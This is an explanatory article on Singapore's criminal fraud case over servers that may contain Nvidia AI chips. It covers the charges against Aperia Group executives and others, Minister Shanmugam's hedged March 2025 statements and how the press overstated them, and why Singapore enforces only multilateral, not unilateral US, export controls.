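# Singapore government statements on the 2025 Nvidia server fraud case and US export controls

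## What is the server fraud case?

The server fraud case is a set of criminal prosecutions in Singapore over computer servers that may have contained Nvidia artificial intelligence (AI) chips subject to US export restrictions. Prosecutors charged the first three men on 27 February 2025, and by mid-November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies. The main allegation is that executives of one Singapore corporate group falsely told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that a company in the group would be the "end user" of the servers, meaning the party that would use them. No court has yet ruled on this allegation.

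The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement mostly about another company in the same inquiry and its former chief. Police have been investigating whether somebody then sent the servers on from Malaysia. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, took questions about the case at a press conference on 3 March 2025. Singapore does not enforce export restrictions that another country imposes unilaterally, so the fraud charges concern what buyers told suppliers, and nobody is accused in Singapore of breaking US export law.

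### Servers, chips and the US rules

An AI server is a complete computer built for a data centre. It holds several graphics processors, which are chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, along with ordinary processors, memory and the networking gear that lets many servers work together. Nvidia designs the graphics processors, and firms such as Dell, Super Micro and Asus build them into servers and sell them. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes one batch of 128 servers, each containing eight graphics processors and valued at up to US$450,000.

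The US began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. The stated worry was mainly military, since chips that train chatbots can also help design weapons. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China until the US extended the rules to cover it in October 2023. The rules have kept changing, and AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) describes Singapore discussing another round with the US that November.

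US export controls still apply to a restricted chip when it is inside a server. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns a separate case in which prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to divert whole servers to China in breach of export control law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls. It writes the rules, decides on licence applications and sometimes checks after a sale that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. It cannot track every shipment, so the controls depend heavily on sellers asking who the end user will be and getting a true answer. A buyer can defeat this check by naming itself as the end user and then passing the goods on. Transshipment, the movement of goods through a port on their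 way to another country, is ordinary business and a large part of what Singapore's port does, so a seller can infer little about the goods' final destination from a delivery address in Singapore.

### Why Singapore was under scrutiny

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant, built at a fraction of the cost of American models. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and the ensuing rout took around US$1 trillion off the value of US technology stocks (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). People in Washington wanted to know which chips DeepSeek had used and how it had got them. DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, have said that they had Nvidia's A100 and H800 processors and acquired them before the US cut off access to each (Lim 2025, *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*, in *Fortune*). The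 Trump administration was looking into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. US lawmakers had also singled out Singapore in a January letter, which called for strict licensing requirements for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

Nvidia's revenue figures for Singapore reflect where customers are invoiced, not where goods are shipped. That revenue grew tenfold in two years, from US$2.3 billion to US$23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, which made the suspicion look plausible at first. But Nvidia put shipments to Singapore-based customers at only 2% of its annual revenue, and a Singapore minister told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that products physically delivered to the country came to less than 1%.

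These numbers are weak evidence for or against smuggling. The accused in this case dealt with server makers, and a chip that Nvidia sold to Dell would not necessarily be recorded under Singapore in Nvidia's books, wherever the finished server went.

The Singapore government says that an anonymous tip-off led to the investigation and that no foreign state asked for it. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported early on that the prosecutions were linked to DeepSeek, without disclosing how it got the information. The main text of the police announcements of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 refers only to servers and does not mention DeepSeek or Nvidia.

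### The raids and the first charges

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) also reports that 22 people and companies were under investigation. Customs began its own inquiry into possible offences under Singapore's customs and import-export laws.

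Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two were Singaporeans, Alan Wei, chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon, its head of sales. Wei is a naturalised citizen who owns or helps to manage at least 15 firms, according to another Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national whom police describe as the controller of a company called Luxuriate Your Life. All three faced a charge of fraud by false representation, with Wei and Woon accused of conspiring to commit it. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

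The first police announcement did not name the suppliers, but prosecutors did on 6 March. They amended the charge against Wei and Woon to name Dell and added a second charge over Super Micro, and they amended Li's charge to name Super Micro. They also charged Li under the Computer Misuse Act, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Lok and Kok report from the charge sheets, in *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, that the alleged lie was an assurance that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient. Police were then examining 42 phones, computers and other devices, and wanted bank statements to trace the money. Prosecutors told the court that police would also seek help from foreign law enforcement.

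At a hearing a week later, on 13 March, the prosecution told the court that the three men's alleged offences amounted to more than US$390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). About US$250 million of that related to Wei and Woon, which leaves roughly US$140 million for Li. The US$390 million figure deserves some caution because it is the prosecution's own, it dates from the first weeks of the investigation, and the police did not repeat it when they announced further charges in April and July 2026.

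### The charges of 2026

More than a year passed before prosecutors charged anyone else. On 2 April 2026 they charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three dishonestly told Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers, when it would not.

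In July, prosecutors charged companies for the first time, and the number of suppliers in the case rose to three. The fullest official account is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), which groups Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II) as the "Aperia Group". Wei, Woon and Jenny Lim are now accused of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus, over the same period, that one of the group's companies would be the end user. According to the police, the companies face charges because the three people made these statements as key officers of the group.

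The police do not describe Li as part of the Aperia conspiracy. They allege separately that he misled Super Micro twice in November 2023 about servers that Luxuriate Your Life meant to buy. He allegedly said that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was one of its employees. Luxuriate Your Life faces two fraud charges over the same statements. Li also faces one charge each of fraudulent trading, abetting unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and abetting a director of another company in neglecting his duties.

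Police have barred the sale of a house valued at about S$55 million, which Wei bought in 2024, and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. They allege that about S$38 million of the money for the house came from crime, as did about S$3.2 million of the S$5.8 million that Wei received in personal accounts. Woon and Jenny Lim each face a money laundering charge over about S$1.2 million, most of which allegedly came from crime. Both police measures preserve the assets while the case runs, and no court has confiscated them.

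The most recent charges came on 13 November 2026, against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global. Police allege that the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and that they had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global faces 35, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi faces 41 counts for allegedly consenting to what the companies did.

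News reports are inconsistent about these last charges. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) calls them money laundering in its first sentence and consent to fraud in its second. They are almost certainly money laundering. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them that way, and EconoTimes, drawing on the police, places them under Singapore's 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime. The penalty also fits, since Shi faces up to 10 years on each count, the maximum for money laundering, while fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years. The confusion may come from Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), whose full title names fraud by false representation, the offence underlying the whole case. The reports also differ on the date, with Tan's *Man handed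 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) giving 12 November, and the police announcement and the other reports giving 13 November.

| Defendant | Position | Charges as of mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
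| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 3 others |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 money laundering |
| Aperia International | Company | 5 fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Company | 2 fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Company | 1 fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Company | 2 fraud |
| Superphi | Company | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Company | 35 money laundering |

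If Aperia International passed 917 servers to two other companies, as the November charges allege, it is hard to see how it was their end user. That still would not show that any of the servers reached China. *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Aperia Cloud Services bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked those servers to an AI firm in Shanghai. Bloomberg did not say how the equipment was acquired. The date would also matter, because the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023.

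### Pleas and hearings

Gao, in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*, reports that Wei pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026 and that his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". The Aperia companies deny wrongdoing, and their lawyers say that they and Wei will contest every charge. In a statement quoted by Alkhatib, the lawyers asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and noted that the deals involved suppliers and customers in several jurisdictions. They may argue in court that the rules were hard to follow at the time, but so far this is only suggested by a press statement. Woon, Jenny Lim and Li had not indicated a plea by 6 July, and the November reports give none for Shi. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of anything.

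The court set pre-trial conferences for Wei and the three Aperia companies for 14 August 2026. Shi, Superphi and NJ Global are due back in court on 4 January 2027. News reports up to mid-November 2026 mention no trial date or verdict for any defendant.

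## What did Shanmugam say on 3 March 2025, and how sure was he?

Shanmugam said that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, that they might contain Nvidia chips, and that he did not know where they had ended up. He stressed early on that the information was "very preliminary". He was then minister for home affairs and law, and was speaking four days after prosecutors brought the first charges. The Singapore Police Force had not mentioned Malaysia when it announced those charges. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records his opening statement and his answers to reporters.

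### How firmly he made each claim

For the most part he kept what the authorities knew apart from what they had "assessed" and what they did not know.

| Subject | What he said | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | An anonymous tip-off, not from any "country or sovereign entity" | Fact |
| Suppliers | Dell and Super Micro supplied Singapore-based companies | Fact, based on documents |
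| Route | The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia | Fact |
| Nvidia chips | The servers "may contain Nvidia chips" | Assessment |
| US controls | The servers may contain items "subject to US export controls" | Assessment |
| Declared destination | There "may have been false representation" | Assessment |
| Final destination | "we do not know for certain at this point" | Unknown |
| China and DeepSeek | He would share any such information "at an appropriate time" | Unknown |
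| Number of servers | He had no "visibility on the precise numbers" | Unknown |

The origin of the tip-off is the hardest fact to check. An anonymous informant could in principle work for a government, and Shanmugam did not explain how the police had ruled that out. When the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao asked whether Singapore had acted at the Americans' request, he said the US had made no request in the matter. He had a stronger basis for this claim, because the Singapore government would know of any such request. In November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs repeated only this narrower point, that the investigations were not based on a request from any country.

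Shanmugam made separate claims about whether the servers contained Nvidia chips and whether they contained anything controlled. A server can contain one without the other, because US rules have allowed Nvidia to sell some chips into China and also restrict some chips made by other companies. He said "may" about both, and both times he added that he could not put it more strongly.

It is a little odd that Shanmugam was not more definite, because an order for an AI server normally specifies the graphics processors, and police had seized documents five days earlier. He told reporters that the information was preliminary and that he could not disclose some of it while investigations were going on. The servers had also left Singapore, so police presumably could not inspect them. He was not willing to go further than "may" in public, but investigators may have been surer in private.

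Bloomberg asked whether any chips had gone to China, particularly to DeepSeek. Shanmugam replied that there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone on from Malaysia, but that he did not want to speculate. He did not say what the basis was. He was cautious even about the three men whom prosecutors had already charged, saying that they "may have made fraudulent representations" and that the final charges would depend on what investigators learnt. Prosecutors amended the charges three days later.

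### Why he called the case "unrelated" to US export controls

Near the start of his statement, Shanmugam mentioned speculation that the case was linked to possible evasion of US export controls on advanced Nvidia chips. "This case is unrelated," he said. He later said that the servers might contain items under those controls, and that if they did, Singapore would be happy to support any US investigation. Taken literally, these remarks conflict, because a case that may involve controlled goods and a false destination can hardly be unrelated to export controls.

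He was most likely describing where the inquiry came from and which law it applied. In his next few sentences, he said that Singapore was conducting an independent investigation, prompted by a tip-off, and had found potential breaches of "our domestic laws". He added that a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' destination would be an offence under Singapore law, which would be true whether or not the US restricted the goods. When the Financial Times asked about a Singapore entity under EU sanctions, he sent the reporter to the Ministry of Trade and Industry and said, "I'm a policeman – I deal with fraud".

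His other answers also support this reading. When The Straits Times asked him directly about links to Nvidia and Bloomberg asked about China, he could have said that the case had nothing to do with chip smuggling, but he did not. Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, understood him in much the same way, reporting that the case "isn't tied directly" to US export controls.

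The reading works less well for the motive behind the alleged fraud. Shanmugam explained to The Wall Street Journal that fraud means making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. A supplier that knew where the goods were really going might refuse a sale for commercial reasons, but with AI servers the obvious reason is US export law. If the accused lied, as the prosecution alleges, the US controls probably explain why. The case is therefore legally separate from the controls, but its facts are probably connected to them. "Independent", a word Shanmugam also used, would have been more accurate than "unrelated".

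Singapore police have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-incorporated AI computing company, since February 2025 as part of the same inquiry. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026), the US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation of the company in 2024 over potential export control violations. The Ministry of Home Affairs maintains that Singapore first learnt of the US interest in Megaspeed in June 2025. If that is right, the two governments were separately investigating the same company on the day of the press conference, and Shanmugam did not know it. His claim of independence still holds, but the subject matter of the inquiries overlapped more than "unrelated" suggests.

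### What he told reporters about US criticism and new laws

The Wall Street Journal also asked how Singapore was responding to members of the US House of Representatives who had named it as a possible channel for restricted chips. Shanmugam said that Singapore had begun this investigation itself and that the charges were serious. He said Singapore would be happy to receive and act on any US information suggesting a breach of Singapore's laws. He also said he assumed that Singapore was not the only place where such servers went, and that in this case they had gone to "a country other than China".

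The remark about China is accurate but does little to address the lawmakers' worry about chips reaching China through other countries. Servers sent first to Malaysia could still have gone on to China, and Shanmugam had just acknowledged some basis for thinking that they had left Malaysia.

Nikkei Asia asked whether the government would tighten the law on moving chips and servers across borders. "The issue is not with the law," Shanmugam replied. "We have the laws." He said the issue was enforcement, and that Singapore was enforcing its laws. He thought the existing laws were adequate for the domestic side of the problem, but he did not rule out changing them if more facts emerged.

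This position is reasonable on punishment, because the maximum sentence for this fraud is already long, but it is less convincing on detection. Shanmugam said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, and he did not say whether the authorities would otherwise have noticed the shipments. When the broadcaster CNA asked about new checks to prevent a repeat, he referred the question to the trade ministry.

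Shanmugam returned several times to the limits of what one country can do. The goods had passed along a chain of countries, each of which could enforce only its own laws, and Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". This was his best argument, because Singapore's police cannot search a data centre in Malaysia or seize a supplier's records in the US. Finding out where the servers went therefore depended partly on other governments, and he said he had asked both countries for information.

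### How news reports turned "may" into "likely"

Several news outlets made Shanmugam sound surer than he was. The Straits Times did so on 3 March, in a report that also ran in The Star as *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). The wording is "likely" in the headline, "might" in the first sentence, and "may" in his quoted words about Nvidia chips. The article also paraphrases him as saying that the servers "likely contained" items under US export controls.

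Later paraphrases were stronger. A mid-March court report, *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Singapore Law Watch, 2025), paraphrases him as saying that the servers "most likely contained" such items. In July 2026, Nadine Chua of The Straits Times still attributed "most likely" to the authorities, in an article that also described the servers as "possibly embedded" with Nvidia chips.

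The evidence suggests that Shanmugam did not say "likely" aloud, although it is conceivable that he did and the ministry softened the word in its transcript. None of these reports puts "likely" inside a direct quotation. An AFP story published by Free Malaysia Today, *Possible Nvidia chip servers shipped to S’pore ended up in Malaysia* (2025), quotes his words "may contain Nvidia chips" and his remark that this was the highest he could put it. Gao and Hawkins also quote "may", and they paraphrase his remark on export controls as saying that the chips "could potentially" bring the servers under US restrictions.

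Other reports dropped the qualification. The Star's *Malaysia data centre market shaken by Singapore’s chip smuggling probe* (2025) describes servers "containing the prized chips", two days after Shanmugam declined to confirm that they contained any. The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025) calls the fraud alleged but treats the chips' presence as fact. Free Malaysia Today's *Miti probing case of Nvidia-powered servers shipped to Malaysia* (2025) departs furthest from what Shanmugam said, reporting that Singapore had said the chips were sent in violation of US sanctions, a claim he did not make at the press conference.

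A few reports are inaccurate in subtler ways. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) describes the authorities as "ascertaining" that the servers may contain Nvidia chips, which makes a possibility sound like a finding. Lok and Kok make Shanmugam sound more cautious than he was. They accurately report that officials did not say whether the chips were subject to US controls, but they omit his assessment that the servers might contain controlled items.

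Tan also writes that the case "came to light after" a US investigation into DeepSeek's chips. The order is right, because Bloomberg reported on the US investigation in late January 2025 and the Singapore raids came about a month later. But many readers will take the sentence to mean that the Americans uncovered the case, and Shanmugam denied that.

Shanmugam said only that it was possible that restricted US goods had passed through Singapore. Anyone who read only the "most likely" versions would conclude that he had judged it probable.

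### Which of his unknowns have later statements settled?

Officials have since given a partial count of the servers. The charges of November 2026 cover 917, excluding any that Luxuriate Your Life bought. Police have not said how many of the 917 went to Malaysia.

In its published statements, Singapore has said at most that the servers "may" contain Nvidia chips, and the ministry's November 2026 statement does not mention the chips. That month, AsiaOne referred to servers "said to carry" Nvidia chips.

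If the roughly US$250 million that prosecutors linked to Wei and Woon paid for the 917 servers, each cost about US$270,000. That is far more than an ordinary server costs, but plausible for one full of high-end AI chips. However, the two figures are from 20 months apart and may not cover the same machines, so this is only weak evidence that the servers contained such chips.

It is still unclear whether Malaysia was the last stop. The Ministry of Home Affairs did not say in November 2026, and Malaysian officials have not said publicly either. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the Malaysian minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail declined to say whether the authorities had found evidence to support the allegations. Malaysia's trade ministry was still trying to find out whether chips brought into the country, "if any",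 had been lawfully re-exported, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). The phrase "if any" suggests that the ministry had not yet confirmed that any chips had arrived.

The closest thing to an official answer about China is a US allegation against Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that US authorities allege the company diverted advanced AI chips to China, and that the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country would continue to investigate the company. But the US allegation does not show where the servers in the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life charges went, or that DeepSeek received any of them.

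The Singapore trials may not settle the matter. Prosecutors could win convictions over the end-user statements without proving where the servers ended up.

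## Why does Singapore not enforce US export controls, and what does it enforce instead?

Singapore enforces export controls that groups of states have agreed on, because it has written them into its own law. It does not enforce controls that the US or any other country imposes alone. It does prosecute dishonesty, so if someone in Singapore lies to get around a US restriction, the lie may be a crime there even though breaking the restriction is not.

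Ministers said in early 2025 that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. They said it still expects companies to take those controls into account, and that it acts against companies that use deception in Singapore to evade them. The substance of this position has barely changed since.

### How ministers built the position

The government's initial position was narrower. On 1 February 2025, in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025), the government said that it expected "US companies, like Nvidia" to comply with US export controls and Singapore law. It did not discuss whether Singapore had to enforce the US rules or what it expected of non-US companies.

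Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February that Singapore did not "currently" have a legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). He said all companies operating in Singapore should still take such controls into account where they applied to their international business. He promised to investigate any company that used "deceptive or dishonest practices" to evade controls that applied to it. Singapore Customs would also help foreign investigators as far as Singapore law allowed.

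Singapore's position is vaguest on what it expects of companies. A company could take a US rule into account and still decide to ignore it. Later in the same sitting, Tan said more strongly that companies were "expected to abide by" other countries' controls, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Later official statements went back to "take into account", and none mentions a penalty for a company that openly disregards a foreign rule.

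On 4 April 2025, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry sent a joint advisory to traders and the agents who file customs paperwork for them. Singapore Customs' *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), which does not name the US, encourages businesses to screen their customers and end users, watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and take legal advice where necessary.

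The advisory's central sentence, that the government "does not condone" businesses deliberately using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' controls, is almost word for word what Tan told Parliament six weeks earlier. The checklist was new to this series of statements, but it is only advice. WorldECR's trade press article *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025) therefore seems to overstate the change when it calls the level of warning "unprecedented". In *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries’ export controls*, the law firm Reed Smith takes the advisory to mean that the government expects compliance beyond Singapore's own controls. This is a fair reading, but the expectation is not a legal duty.

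Shanmugam stated this position most firmly a year later. The MP Louis Chua had asked whether Singapore was investigating anyone for possible breaches of US export controls, following a US indictment in March 2026 over AI technology diverted to China. "Singapore will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws," Shanmugam replied in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). His reply ruled out enforcing foreign controls voluntarily, which Tan had left open by saying only that Singapore had no duty to enforce them.

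### Multilateral and unilateral controls

A multilateral export control is a restriction that a group of states or the UN Security Council has agreed on, while a unilateral export control is one that a single country imposes on its own. Tan gave the US restrictions on advanced chips as an example of a unilateral control.

Singapore implements multilateral controls mainly through the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which came into force in January 2003. The act governs the transfer of strategic goods and technology, and of anything that could help make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. It also governs brokering, which means arranging deals in these items between other parties (*Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, 2002, Singapore Statutes Online).

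Tan named four international regimes that Singapore's list of controlled goods follows:

- the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses
- the Australia Group, for chemical and biological weapons
- the Missile Technology Control Regime
- the Nuclear Suppliers Group

A company needs a permit to export listed goods, and transshipping them without a required permit can also be an offence. Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control* describes a "catch-all" rule that extends the controls to any item intended or likely to be used for weapons of mass destruction.

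The act applies to anything that meets the technical specifications in its list, so it could cover some AI servers. Ministers did not say in these statements whether the servers in the fraud case met those specifications, and none of the charges up to mid-November 2026 were under the act.

Singapore is therefore willing to stop sensitive goods at its port, but it objects to other countries deciding alone which goods those should be. The lack of a legal duty explains why officials do not enforce the US chip restrictions now, but not why the government has left the law that way, since Parliament could copy the restrictions into Singapore law.

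### Why Singapore has not adopted the US rules

Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, gave the main reason in the same parliamentary debate. He said Singapore would enforce export rules that countries had agreed on together, but was not legally obliged to enforce the separate rules that each of the world's 200 countries could issue.

On its own, this argument shows only that Singapore could not sensibly enforce every country's export controls. Singapore could still choose to enforce one country's. He gave the missing reason at the end of his answer, when he said that in a divided world he had to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". China also restricts some exports unilaterally, including certain minerals. If Singapore enforced American restrictions aimed at China, it would have a hard time refusing to enforce Chinese restrictions aimed at the US.

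Balakrishnan also argued that a small trading state like Singapore, whose trade is three times its gross domestic product, depends on free trade and on rules that apply to everyone. He said this did not make evasion acceptable, because companies that used Singapore's reputation to deceive others would damage that reputation.

The public statements mostly support his claim of even-handedness, though nobody outside the government can check what ministers say privately in Beijing. Tan's reply, Shanmugam's opening statement in March 2025 and the customs advisory all state that the policy applies to all trading partners.

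In practice, though, the policy helps the US more than China, at least on chips. At the March press conference, Shanmugam described joint sessions at which US and Singapore agencies explained American export controls to companies in Singapore, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript. Singapore has an obvious reason to help. Balakrishnan told Parliament that the country needs advanced chips for its own use but does not make them, so it has to pay attention to the rules of the countries that do.

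In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in Canberra, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that companies should not use Singapore to get around them. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) also reports him saying that the two governments were working on a way for America to do its own enforcement.

### One sale, three possible breaches

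Suppose a company in Singapore orders 100 AI servers from an American supplier, planning to send them through Malaysia to a buyer in China. The servers contain chips that require a US licence to be sent to China. The company tells the supplier that it will keep the servers for its own data centre. It then tells Singapore Customs that their final destination is Malaysia, and has them sent on from there to the buyer without anyone applying for a licence.

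| What the company does | What it may break | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the supplier that it will keep the servers | Section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code | Singapore police and prosecutors |
| Gives Singapore Customs a false final destination | Singapore's customs and trade laws | Singapore Customs and prosecutors |
| Sends the servers to China without a licence | US export controls | US authorities |

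The US rules still apply after the servers have left America because they also cover re-exports, which are shipments of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) describes the US licence rule of November 2026 as covering exports, re-exports and transfers within a country.

Singapore would prosecute the statement to the supplier as fraud by false representation. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2023), section 424B makes it an offence to make a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly" in connection with a contract for goods or services. Section 424A covers fraud not directly connected with such a contract.

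The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explains that lawmakers had in mind schemes whose victims are hard to identify, such as banks rigging the Libor interest rate. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the false statement deceived anyone. In the example, the company could be guilty even if the supplier's salesman privately guessed where the servers were going. The section does not cover honest business mistakes or ordinary contract disputes.

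The section came into force on 28 July 2023, a few months before the first alleged statement in the server case. If the accused had made the same statements before the section took effect, prosecutors would have needed a different offence, such as cheating, which requires proof that somebody was deceived.

Shanmugam's March 2025 account of the alleged fraud does not quite match the charges. He told reporters that companies may have given "our agencies" inaccurate declarations about the servers' ultimate destination, mostly in customs-related documents. If so, he said, "our agencies would have been defrauded, and that's the basis of investigations". That would fall in the second row of the table, but the fraud charges belong in the first because they rest on what the accused allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Singapore Law Watch's report on the March amendments shows that even the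 original charge against Wei and Woon was about a supplier. A lie to a customs officer also seems to fit section 424A or the customs laws better than section 424B, which Shanmugam cited.

He may have been describing the whole inquiry, which included a separate customs investigation, rather than the charges. The difference also probably reflects what prosecutors can prove. To show that a company gave a false final destination, they need to know where the goods went, and much of that evidence is abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs said in November 2026 that police had to check the companies' declarations against records in other jurisdictions. It may be easier to show that a company was not the end user, since records of a resale within Singapore could be enough. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had not charged anyone in the case with a false customs declaration.

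### What Singapore law does not reach

Suppose the company in the example never lies. It tells the supplier that it intends to resell the servers and tells Singapore Customs that they are going to China. Sending them there without a licence still breaks US rules, but Singapore has no obvious offence to charge unless the servers are on its own list of strategic goods or are likely to end up in a weapons of mass destruction programme.

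US export controls also bind the supplier, which narrows this gap. A careful American supplier would refuse to sell goods meant for China, so a buyer who wants them for China usually has to lie to somebody.

However, a company might get around US export controls without committing fraud. A second company might buy the servers from the first without promising the American supplier anything, and then declare its shipment accurately. Or a buyer might intend to keep the servers but sell them a year later when business is bad. Its original statement was true when it made it, so it would be hard to call that fraud. A company could even keep the servers where it promised and rent their computing power to customers in China over the internet. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 requires large data centres to get a licence for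 that, but this too is a US rule rather than Singapore law.

Ministers have occasionally sounded as if Singapore would act in these cases too. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Lawrence Wong promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to circumvent other countries' export controls or that breach its laws. Taken literally, this includes circumvention that involves no lie. A few days earlier, the Ministry of Home Affairs had said more precisely that Singapore did not condone circumvention "through fraud or dishonest practices".

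The government has tightened its paperwork requirements somewhat. Singapore Customs told traders in *Circular 09/2025* (2025) to describe goods accurately and in full, so that it could see more clearly what was passing through. Better descriptions should make false declarations easier to catch, but they don't stop an accurately declared shipment that breaks only US law.

On 27 November 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring, according to *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (Lim, 2026). The government had not decided which measures to take. Gan said that Singapore already monitored companies' activities at home quite comprehensively but had no information about some of what they did abroad.

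### What the 22% and 1% figures mean

Much of the suspicion about Singapore came from Nvidia attributing 22% of its revenue to the country in its third financial quarter, which ended in October 2024. That figure was based on where Nvidia sent its bills. Tan told Parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and went mainly to major enterprises and the Singapore government.

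Both figures are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, so less than US$1 of every US$22 that Nvidia billed to Singapore was for goods delivered there. More than 95% of the billed value was for goods delivered elsewhere.

Large companies often handle purchasing for many countries through one regional office. For example, an American cloud company could order chips through its Singapore subsidiary, pay the bill there and have the chips delivered to a data centre in Texas. Nvidia said many customers used their Singapore entities to buy chips for products bound for the US and other Western countries. It also said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore.

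The figures show that Singapore was not taking in a fifth of Nvidia's output, but they do not show where the rest went. For that, the ministry relied on Nvidia, which had an interest in giving a reassuring explanation. Neither minister gave Parliament a breakdown by country.

### Criticism from Jamus Lim and US lawmakers

In the February debate, Jamus Lim, an opposition MP and economist, pressed ministers on Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue. He put it at around 20% of US$91 billion over nine months. That would be about US$18 billion, so the "$7 billion" in the official transcript is presumably a slip. Lim thought the large share came from "legitimate accounting practices" but would still invite action from the US.

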